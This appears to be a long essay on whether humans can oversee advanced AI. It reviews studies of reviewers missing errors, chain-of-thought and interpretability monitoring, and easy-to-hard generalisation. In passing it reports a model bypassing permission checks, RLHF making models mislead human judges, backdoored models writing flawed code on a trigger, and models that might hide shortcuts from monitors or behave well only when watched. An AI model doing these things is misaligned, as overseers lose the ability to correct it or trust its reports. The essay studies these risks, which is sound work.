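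Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful idea, because it treats intelligence as a single scale on which machines will overtake people and keep going. They think that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people have always used technology to increase theirs. On this view, a powerful AI system should be compared with a group of people who have good tools, including other AI systems, rather than with one unaided reviewer.

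Narayanan and Kapoor point to the many safeguards between approving everything a model does and trusting it completely, which much of the discussion of oversight treats as the only options. Engineers already use such safeguards for other complicated systems. A bank, for example, doesn't need to understand every line of its payment software. It can cap the amount the software can move in a day, compare the results with a separate set of accounts, require a second approval for large transfers and reverse the ones that turn out to be wrong. None of these safeguards depends on the software being honest. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a system that interprets instructions in disastrous ways to fail at small jobs first, so that nobody gives it a big one.

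In November 2026 they returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects.

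They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This supports their view that AI won't soon take over work such as running a government department. But deciding whether an AI system is safe to release is also an open-ended task. If models get much better at writing code but remain poor at judging what it might do, people will have more code to check and not much more help judging it.

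Safeguards around an AI system work best when someone outside the system controls them. AI companies use new models for their own research before anyone else has them, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't delay the stage that concerns Bowkis and colleagues. At Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 occasionally bypassed permission checks, which are the kind of safeguard Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

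Institutions also learn largely from failure. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and airlines changed their practices. That works if early failures are small and visible. A model that behaved well in small jobs because it was being watched would pass the test that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, and so would one whose mistakes nobody could recognise. Their case is strong if AI goes wrong gradually, as they give reasons to expect, but their approach would offer little protection otherwise.

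### Counting the wrong rules

Pessimists sometimes argue that a model has probably learned a rule its developers didn't want, because a huge number of rules would fit its training data and only a few of those are intended. In a 2024 essay, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never work.

Suppose a network has learned to label short programs as safe or unsafe and is now given 1,000 new ones. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sets of answers, and for each one, some rule produces those answers and also fits the training data perfectly. If training picked among these rules at random, the network would usually get about 500 right, and its chance of getting at least 600 right would be about one in seven billion. Trained networks routinely do far better than this on new examples, so training must favour some rules very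 strongly over others. Counting the bad rules is therefore almost no help in predicting which rule a network will learn.

This is a good answer to arguments that rely on counting the rules a model could learn, but Christiano and colleagues didn't argue that way. Their concern is one particular, fairly natural rule, the human simulator. Knowing that training avoids absurd rules doesn't settle which of two sensible rules it will produce. Most of the successes also come from new examples that resemble the training examples, and there is evidence that training on a narrow task can give a model unintended traits that extend beyond that task.

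Pope made a broader case in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, an October 2023 debate with Liron Shapira. He said that alignment had "been basically solved" by RLHF and by training models to imitate people. He meant this in roughly the sense that car suspension was solved in the 1960s. Engineers knew how to make suspensions and kept improving them as cars got faster, though a suspension from that time would do badly on a modern sports car. He expected existing methods to work imperfectly on superintelligent systems but well enough to prevent human extinction, and he put the chance of disaster at 4 per cent.

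Shapira asked what would happen when people could no longer give sensible feedback. For example, a user might have to decide whether to put a string of DNA from a future model into an organism. The user would have no idea, might approve it because it looked harmless, and could find out two days later that it was deadly.

Pope didn't expect a model to become that capable without people also having a way to judge it. He argued that for anything a model is good at, something in its training must have distinguished good performance from bad, whether human labels or experimental results, and that people should be able to make at least some sense of it. The Riemann proof partly supports his argument, since mathematicians could trust the checker's verdict on an argument they couldn't follow. But information that teaches a model to do a task well may not reveal whether it does harm along the way.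 For example, a laboratory test might show that a piece of DNA produces the right protein without showing what else it does.

Pope also rejected Yudkowsky's comparison with natural selection. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and Pope thought human abilities grew suddenly because people began passing on what they had learned. He saw no similar waste in AI training whose removal would produce a similar leap. He thought the human brain was a better comparison. It has a fairly simple "steering system" that supplies rewards and a much more capable "learning system" that responds to them, and people mostly end up wanting what they find rewarding. If he is right, the brain is an example of a weak supervisor training a strong student reasonably well. Shapira replied that the steering system usually gets another chance to correct a mistake, but wouldn't if the first serious mistake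 were irreversible.

In an earlier essay, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope advises against rewarding AI systems for bad actions. That is sensible, but developers can follow this advice only if they recognise the bad actions.

Someone can agree with Pope about existing models without accepting his conclusion. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", though he still considered the problem unsolved. One reader summarized his position as saying that nobody can test whether today's methods scale until there are models smarter than people. The same reader thought developers could get around this by using existing models, which the reader considered fairly clever and very well aligned, to monitor the next generation. A commenter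 on *Sharp Left Turn discourse* also expects smooth progress to let developers correct each generation before the next, but warns that self-improving AI systems could break the pattern. The games that Engels and colleagues studied also suggest that this kind of staged oversight gets less reliable as models get stronger.

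## How well people catch errors in AI work

The reviewers who judged 60 per cent of long programs correctly were only an illustration, but researchers have also measured how often people catch errors in AI work. People miss a lot of them, often while feeling sure of themselves. How far this supports the pessimists depends on why the checking fails:

- The work may be *too hard*. The reviewer would get it wrong even with plenty of time and good reason to be suspicious.
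- It may be *too plausible*. The reviewer knows enough to find the error, but the work looks finished and nothing prompts a closer look.
- It may be *too plentiful*. The reviewer would find the error in a single piece of work, but has hundreds to get through.

People may miss errors in AI work because it is too hard for them to judge, because it looks plausible, or because there is too much of it. Only the first case directly tests whether humans can monitor systems more capable than themselves. In the other two, people miss errors through inattention, which can happen even when the model is less capable than the reviewer. Inattention still matters because a reward model learns from a mistaken approval whether the reviewer was careless or lacked the knowledge to spot the error, but better tools and working habits might fix it.

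### Errors that look right

Training on human approval could make a model's work more convincing without making it better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They fine-tuned both with RLHF and had people judge work from before and after training. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each. Ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

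Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which is roughly how their reviewers checked the code. The table shows the share of wrong work that people approved.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
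| Questions | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones but still made more mistakes.

People could have judged this work correctly with more time. Other people, working without a time limit, had determined the right answers and written the full tests for the programs. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so finishing one in three minutes would require reading more than 1,200 words a minute, several times the normal speed. The experiment tests how well hurried people judge convincing work, not what happens when people can't judge the work at all.

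The size of the effect is also in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found what they consider major bugs in the code. The training software had cut the passages so short that they usually lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model received no passage at all. Under those conditions, training can make a model's answers more convincing but is unlikely to make them more accurate. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the experiments, without the human judges, using full passages and a newer model, and this time training made the answers more accurate.

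The original team replied that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that they had hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate reviewers with no time to read it. Chandna and colleagues were less sure that bugs explained the programming result. They accepted that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but objected that this experiment doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary training.

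### Thirty-six programmers and a silent defect

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied plausible errors in code written by an AI agent. It gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each to complete with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, the code contained a *silent defect*, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

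One program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the fault, but testing a £20 charge followed by a £20 refund would have, because the balance would have been £20 instead of zero.

People found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The 71 cases ended like this:

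| Where the checking ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a requirement that turned out to be fine | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Found and fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the failures, the person never produced any evidence of the defect. In the other nine, they had the evidence and still failed, so those are the failures most likely to have happened because the work was too hard. Ability probably also affected some of the 34, since self-described beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent.

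But people got better at fixing defects faster than their programming skills could have improved. They fixed 28 per cent of the defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had performed. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second round, but they targeted them better. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". This suggests that many of the early failures happened because people had no reason to look closely.

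Suspicion may wear off quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so they are only weak evidence. People caught 75 per cent of the defects in one task and 8 per cent in another, so the overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

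Bad work may look good for reasons that have little to do with its content. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

People can also notice an error and do little about it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that judges teaching videos. Experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings about as often when the system was wrong (21 per cent) as when it was right (17 per cent).

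Those catch rates would become less useful as a model improved. Suppose a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and reviewers perform as the experts did. Out of 1,000 outputs, they would catch 22 of the 50 errors and raise 95 false alarms, so the share of their objections that were justified would be

$$\frac{22}{22+95} \approx 0.19.$$

A developer who received 117 objections, four in five of them mistaken, might reasonably start to ignore them. The remaining 28 errors would go through without objection.

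### More than anyone can read

People's attention is limited even when they have little to read. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people which of two unfamiliar texts they preferred and then secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants missed 91 per cent of the swaps. They needed no expertise to know which text they had just chosen, so the cause was inattention or perhaps weak initial preferences.

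Developers might not notice when wrong labels damage a reward model. Wu corrupted the labels used to train reward models and found that the reward signal fell by half only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong. Even then, the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy hardly changed.

AI agents add a great deal of volume to this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Several described shortcuts for reviewing finished work:

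- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Reviewers skim mostly because there is so much to review. One developer pointed out that every time an agent fixes something, the whole program needs another review, because the agent may have changed other parts too. Relying on passing tests is more like the case of the silent defects, where the work looked finished. Of the three, only trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject involves work that may be beyond the reviewer. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

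People varied a lot in how closely they checked their agents' work. One developer read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would ask exactly how the code behaved. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same large technology company, and most gave their agents fairly small jobs, so the interviews show what kinds of shortcuts people take but not how common they are. Agents have also become much more capable since the interviews and can take on longer jobs.

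In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that heavy use of agents also makes people worse at supervising them. An agent that keeps asking for permission produces "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. And people who no longer write code or analyse data may lose the skills they need to judge an agent's work. If so, reviewers who can judge the work today but have too much of it could later find it too hard to judge. Their position paper draws largely on research into older kinds of automation, so it offers a reason for concern more than a measured effect. Bowkis and colleagues expect similar pressure on people who review AI safety research.

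### Experts with an assistant

Even people with enough time and expertise may not pay attention. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had up to seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science article, find coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article or look at the code themselves.

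| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found, on average | Minor errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| People assisted by ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| Led by ChatGPT | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could affect the article's conclusions. Teams with an assistant found fewer than half as many of these as teams without one. Because the assignment was random, the teams should have been about equally skilled, so the articles can't have been too hard for the assisted teams in particular. The likeliest explanation is that the assistant changed where people looked, though the trial doesn't show how. (The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance.)

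The errors were in research done by people, so the trial measures how an assistant affects human checking and is weak evidence of how well people check an AI's own work. It also took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models. An assistant that found most of the major errors by itself would change the comparison.

Giving people fewer, better-chosen decisions may work better than asking them to watch everything. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out whole social science studies. When the agents worked without human approval, 72 per cent of 100 runs had a critical failure. In another 100 runs, fixed code prepared the data and did the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. The share of runs with a critical failure fell to 16 per cent.

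That is a large improvement, but the main comparison changed the code and the human role at the same time. A smaller test of 80 runs suggests that each change helped on its own. On a separate measure, 35 per cent of the supervised runs still used a method that could not support a claim about cause and effect. Three human experts graded the results, so neither failure rate would include mistakes that experts can't see. The study is good evidence that people can manage a large amount of work by concentrating on a few decisions, provided they can judge those decisions.

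### Work beyond the reviewer

There is much less evidence on work that is too hard for the people checking it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most studies to testing this, because many of its questions were too hard for the people answering them. More than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 1,886 questions on subjects including graduate-level science, factual claims, long documents and deception.

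On the main test questions, the majority answer among people was right 49.9 per cent of the time, and the model was right 68.9 per cent. Xu and colleagues then combined the two by using the human answer when the model seemed unsure. This raised accuracy to 69.3 per cent, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

The model got about 31 per cent of the questions wrong, but people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. People would therefore have corrected fewer than a third of its mistakes even if they had been told exactly when to overrule it. In practice nobody could tell them, because the model's confidence was often just as high when it was wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence gave no indication of whether it was right.

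Showing people the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, helped mainly when the model was right. On questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when its main answer was correct and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues found much the same in law and surgery, where people with help did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

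Breaking questions into parts helped people with long documents but not with detecting deception. In one kind of case, the model split a suspicious conversation about gardening into smaller questions about gardening, none of which were about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

People did better than the model on some tasks. They scored 83.3 per cent to the model's 81.7 on one set of questions about hidden agendas, and they were better at noticing social manipulation, though the model was better at noticing technical threats. Because people and the model make different errors, a better method of combining their judgements might improve accuracy. Experts would presumably have done better on the science questions.

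*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. Most of the experiments used AI systems much older than today's, and many involved narrow tasks such as classification. But if the pattern holds, simply adding a human reviewer will help less as models improve, and may make results worse.

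These results support a limited version of the claim, that people struggle to correct a model that knows more than they do. But the reviewers were members of the public, and specialists had already worked out the answers to the hardest questions. None of these studies had leading experts review work too hard for any expert to judge, because scoring the reviewers required known answers.

### Reading the reasoning

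An error that doesn't show in the finished work may show in the reasoning that many models now write out before answering. In 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this reasoning gives developers an unusual opportunity to monitor models. On hard tasks, a model often needs to write down intermediate steps to keep track of them, so a monitor that reads those steps may see a plan to misbehave before the model acts on it. They warned that such monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and that changes in training could easily weaken it.

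Seeing an AI's reasoning should help most with plausible errors, because nothing in the finished work arouses suspicion. It doesn't reduce how much people have to read. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never made a point of looking at an agent's reasoning, and one estimated that the agent's account of why it had done something was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Another model can do the reading, but then someone has to judge how far to trust that model. When the work is too hard for people to check, the reasoning helps only if they, or a monitor they trust, can follow it.

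The warning about training matters because developers may be tempted to penalise bad reasoning as well as bad behaviour. If they penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts, it might stop mentioning them but still take them, and anyone who judged it by its reasoning would overestimate how much its behaviour had improved.

### Reading internal activity

Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. Early results depended heavily on the kind of failure. One detector was tested on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a particular trigger. Given one flawed and one sound program from that model, the detector would rank them correctly 99.3 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on the models they had trained for approval, and it did little better than guessing. The bugs in that training make it hard to know how typical those models were,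 but the comparison still shows that a detector can succeed on a planted fault and fail on a different kind.

In one newer approach, Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. The company reports that these translations include content that doesn't appear in the model's output, so they could help where the written reasoning leaves something out. But each translation is another AI-written account that people have to check, and they can't read the original activity to compare the two.

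## Whether training on easy cases carries over to hard ones

If people can't reliably judge the hardest work, developers could collect judgements only on cases that people get right, train a model on those, and hope it does as well on the rest. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalisation*. In the code review example, reviewers would label only short programs.

Burns and colleagues studied weak supervisors that get many of the labels wrong. When developers train on easy cases, the labels are right but cover only part of the work, so developers still can't use them to tell a model that looks for unsafe code from a human simulator, which predicts what a human would say. The model's behavior on long programs depends on what it already knows and how developers train it.

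### Ten easy examples

Early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, sorted questions from four public datasets by how hard people find them, using measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. They then gave a language model, Llama 2, either easy or hard examples and tested it only on hard questions. Their measure, the *supervision gap recovered*, compares three accuracies on those hard questions:

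$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{after easy examples} - \text{with no examples}}{\text{after hard examples} - \text{with no examples}}$$

If the model gets 50 per cent right with no examples, 58 per cent after easy ones and 60 per cent after hard ones, the SGR is 8/10, or 80 per cent. These were the main results for the largest Llama 2 model:

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR | Margin of error (points) |
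|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | ±10 |
| Science and maths | High school | College | 97% | ±59 |
| General knowledge | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 steps | 72% | ±93 |
| Maths word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | ±60 |

Easy examples were nearly as useful as hard ones, but only the school science figure is at all precise. The results for college science and general knowledge don't differ significantly from zero, partly because there was little improvement for easy examples to match. On the full set of high school and college questions, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy only from 48.3 to 56.8 per cent, and a ratio of two small differences is noisy.

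Hase and colleagues produced these figures by putting eight or ten solved examples in the model's prompt, which isn't training in the usual sense because it doesn't change the model. When they fine-tuned the model on 160 examples instead, the results were similar on three of the datasets and worse on the maths word problems.

Performance fell when the examples were much easier than the test. On college questions, the SGR was 74 per cent with examples from eighth-grade science and 57 per cent with examples from third grade (about age eight). Still, easy data can work better if people label it more accurately. On the high school and college questions, training on easy data gave better results on the hard test than training on hard data once 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard labels were wrong.

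Ten questions for schoolchildren can't teach a model college physics, so it must already have known much of it. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples lead the model to draw on some general internal sense of which statements are true, which would work at any level of difficulty. That would help anyone trying to train an honest reporter. But a model that had learned to answer as a well-informed expert would do just as well on these tests, since its pretraining text is full of experts' answers. The two explanations make different predictions only where experts are wrong or have no answer, and the tests couldn't cover those cases because scoring required known answers. Hase and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

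### A judge trained on easy problems

Another approach is to train a judge on easy problems and have it guide work on hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) expected this to work better than training a problem-solver directly because, as Leike argued, evaluating an answer is often easier than producing one.

They used competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. They trained reward models on solutions to the easy problems, including a kind that scores each step of a solution as well as the final answer. They then had another model make many attempts at each test problem, and took a vote in which each attempt was weighted by its reward model score. Suppose six attempts give the answer 12 and score 0.1 each, while four give 15 and score 0.4 each. The answer 12 would win a simple majority vote, but 15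 wins the weighted vote by 1.6 to 0.6.

Weighted voting beat simple majority voting, especially on the hard problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5 per cent of the whole test right, although neither it nor its judge had trained on solutions to hard problems.

Sun and colleagues also used the judge to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. A smaller model trained this way reached 34.0 per cent on the test, slightly above the previous best of 33.0 per cent for a model trained on all five levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1 to 53.8 per cent. On hard problems it rose from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent, or about three more correct answers out of some 260. In another run, they also trained the model on hard problems, where only the judge provided rewards, and its accuracy on them fell to 10.7 per cent.

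The experiment therefore supports using such a judge to choose between finished answers more strongly than using one to train a model. A judge trained on introductory programming exercises also helped pick better solutions to harder problems, but at competition level the larger model went only from solving one problem in 100 to three.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Later work found much less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that earlier researchers had measured difficulty badly by relying on people's opinions of it. They used the *Rasch model* instead, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for analysing educational tests. It gives every test-taker an ability, θ, and every question a difficulty, β, and relates them like this:

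$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A test-taker with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 12 per cent chance for a question of difficulty 3. Reward models use the same curve for human preferences, with two scores in place of ability and difficulty. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain who got which questions right, so nobody has to decide in advance which questions are hard.

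Kordi and colleagues used language models' results from a public leaderboard to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty. The datasets covered school science, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each had results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models. The researchers divided each dataset's ranked questions into ten equal bins. For each bin, they fine-tuned a model on its questions and tested it on the other nine bins. They did this with seven models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters and compared each score with the same model's score before fine-tuning.

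Training helped most on the difficulty bins next to the one a model had trained on, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a large set of questions on academic and professional subjects, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on the next few bins but worse on the harder half. When the gap was wide enough, training sometimes made a model perform worse than before.

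Transfer from hard to easy was no more reliable. On one set of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at the easy ones. Larger models scored higher overall but showed the same pattern. But training on school science made almost no difference in any direction, and on maths word problems the Qwen models showed moderate transfer while the Llama models mostly showed none.

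Some of the bins were small. The smallest dataset has 756 questions, so each training and test bin had about 76, and a single question could change a test score by 1.3 percentage points. The developers had also fine-tuned the models extensively, so five more passes through a few dozen questions might disturb what the models had learned as well as add to it. But this doesn't explain why the benefit depends on the gap in difficulty, and MMLU-Pro, with about 1,200 questions in each bin, showed the same pattern.

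### Hard for people and hard for models

People and models find different things hard. Kordi and colleagues compared their scores of how difficult questions are for models with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and question length, and found little connection in most cases. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in one mathematics dataset, where the correlation with the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. On MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models.

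The results may be compatible if the questions people find hard are nearly unrelated to the ones models find hard. Many questions that are easy for people would then be hard for models, so the easy examples that Hase and colleagues used could have covered most of the range of difficulty for a model, whereas a single bin in the later study covered a tenth of it.

How hard a case is for people determines whether they can label it, while how hard it is for the model affects how far training on labelled cases will carry over to it. A weak link between the two kinds of difficulty is mildly reassuring, because people can then label some of what models find hard. But people wrote all these test questions and could answer them. Tasks beyond every expert might also be far outside the range of what the model has trained on.

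The training methods differed as well. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen models trained on 802 of the simpler planning problems in a collection. Reinforcement learning transferred best to harder problems, and every other method also improved performance on them except ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers, the method Kordi and colleagues had used.

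### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning on easy tasks has sometimes produced very large gains on hard ones. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and its performance on hard tasks rose by 60.1 points. The hard tasks took place in the same shop, so much of what the model learned on the easy ones, such as how to navigate the shop, presumably applied to the hard ones too.

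Training on easy problems helped less with hard mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model produces one, and on a hard enough problem the model never does. *POPE* (2026) tested whether mixing 256 easy problems with 256 hard ones would help a model find its first solutions to the hard ones. The model improved faster at first, but the share of hard problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts then levelled off below what it reached by training on the hard problems alone.

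Models that already know a subject may need very little supervision. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models by reinforcement learning on just eight mathematics problems. A small Qwen model with extra pretraining in mathematics gained 29.7 percentage points on a standard test, about as much as it gained by the same stage of training with 2,048 problems. A Llama model without that pretraining gained 10.8 points. Qwen models also kept their gains in mathematics and science when up to 70 per cent of the answers used for the rewards were wrong, while Llama's performance worsened at 50 per cent.

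The Llama model earned full marks on its training problems sooner, but it seems to have memorised the answers, because its written reasoning often didn't support them. Rahman and colleagues then trained the version of Llama from before its developers fine-tuned it on more mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning. After that, it too could learn from eight problems or from mostly wrong answers. This fits the idea that supervision draws out what a model learned in pretraining. But Rahman and colleagues had removed every problem that a model failed in all 16 of its first attempts, so they didn't test whether it could learn to solve problems completely beyond it.

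Difficulty seems to matter least when a model learns from a better one. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer, and training encourages each word that a teacher model was more likely to choose than the student was. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared training on 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher solved every time with training on 25,000 that it never solved. Students became almost equally accurate with either set, and grade-school problems alone gave more than 80 per cent of the usual improvement. The students were learning the teacher's way of reasoning, which is visible in the steps the teacher chooses even when it can't finish a problem.

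That is striking evidence that easy problems can teach a general skill, but the model learned the skill from a teacher that already had it. Human reviewers of a superhuman model would be less capable than the model, and could comment on its work but not guide it word by word.

### From checkable work to open-ended work

A task can be very hard and still have an answer that a computer can check. For example, a computer could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if someone found one. Almost all experiments on easy-to-hard generalisation use tasks with known answers, which fuzzy tasks such as planning research don't have.

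Some people expect training on checkable tasks to be enough. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the head of Anthropic predicted "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, Patel objected that this seemed to depend on tasks with verifiable results, and Amodei replied that models already generalise well beyond such tasks. The commentator mostly agrees, but expects models to do less well outside the kinds of task they were trained on. He also points out that more work is checkable than one might think, once you count the checkable parts of larger tasks.

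Bowkis and colleagues don't think the existing evidence shows this kind of transfer. Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues think direct training explains this better than transfer from mathematics and code. People can tell good writing from bad, so developers can train models on writing with human feedback or a model's criticism of its own drafts. If this explanation is right, the success won't extend to fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where human feedback rewards the wrong things.

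They suggest testing models on research that people have finished but the models can't have seen. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues did something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked original authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles a model's training data.

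The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate credit for computing. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the engineering, except with a bug in the software that ran them. Kirgis and coauthors had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors at this stage.

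The research itself was poor. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, much like the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

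The agents weren't cheating. They dropped attractive claims that their results didn't support, and their code let others reproduce the findings. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and gave them plenty of criticism, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the second question with different software, made most of the same mistakes, though it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

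This shows a gap between the two abilities, but the study didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't show how much training one ability improves the other. It covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

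The graders could recognise bad research because they had spent months on the same questions, and few reviewers of an AI's work will have done that. AI reviewers might replace human ones. In this study, they raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but they mixed serious objections with minor ones and mostly called the papers "weak" rejections. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train agents to do better research. But the study had two bad papers and no good one, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

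## Whether trained behaviour holds in unfamiliar situations

A model can face situations unlike those in its training even when its tasks are no harder. It may have new tools, an unusual user, or a chance to misbehave that never came up in training. This is called distribution shift, and it is the problem the office-cleaning robot had on the factory floor.

After a shift, a model may become bad at its job. The robot might keep bumping into the machinery. Or it might navigate well but throw out every small metal part it sees, because in offices any small thing on the floor was rubbish. This second failure would be *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model stays capable but pursues something its developers didn't intend. It is usually more worrying, since people soon notice a clumsy robot and its clumsiness limits what it can do.

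### The coin and the ring of stones

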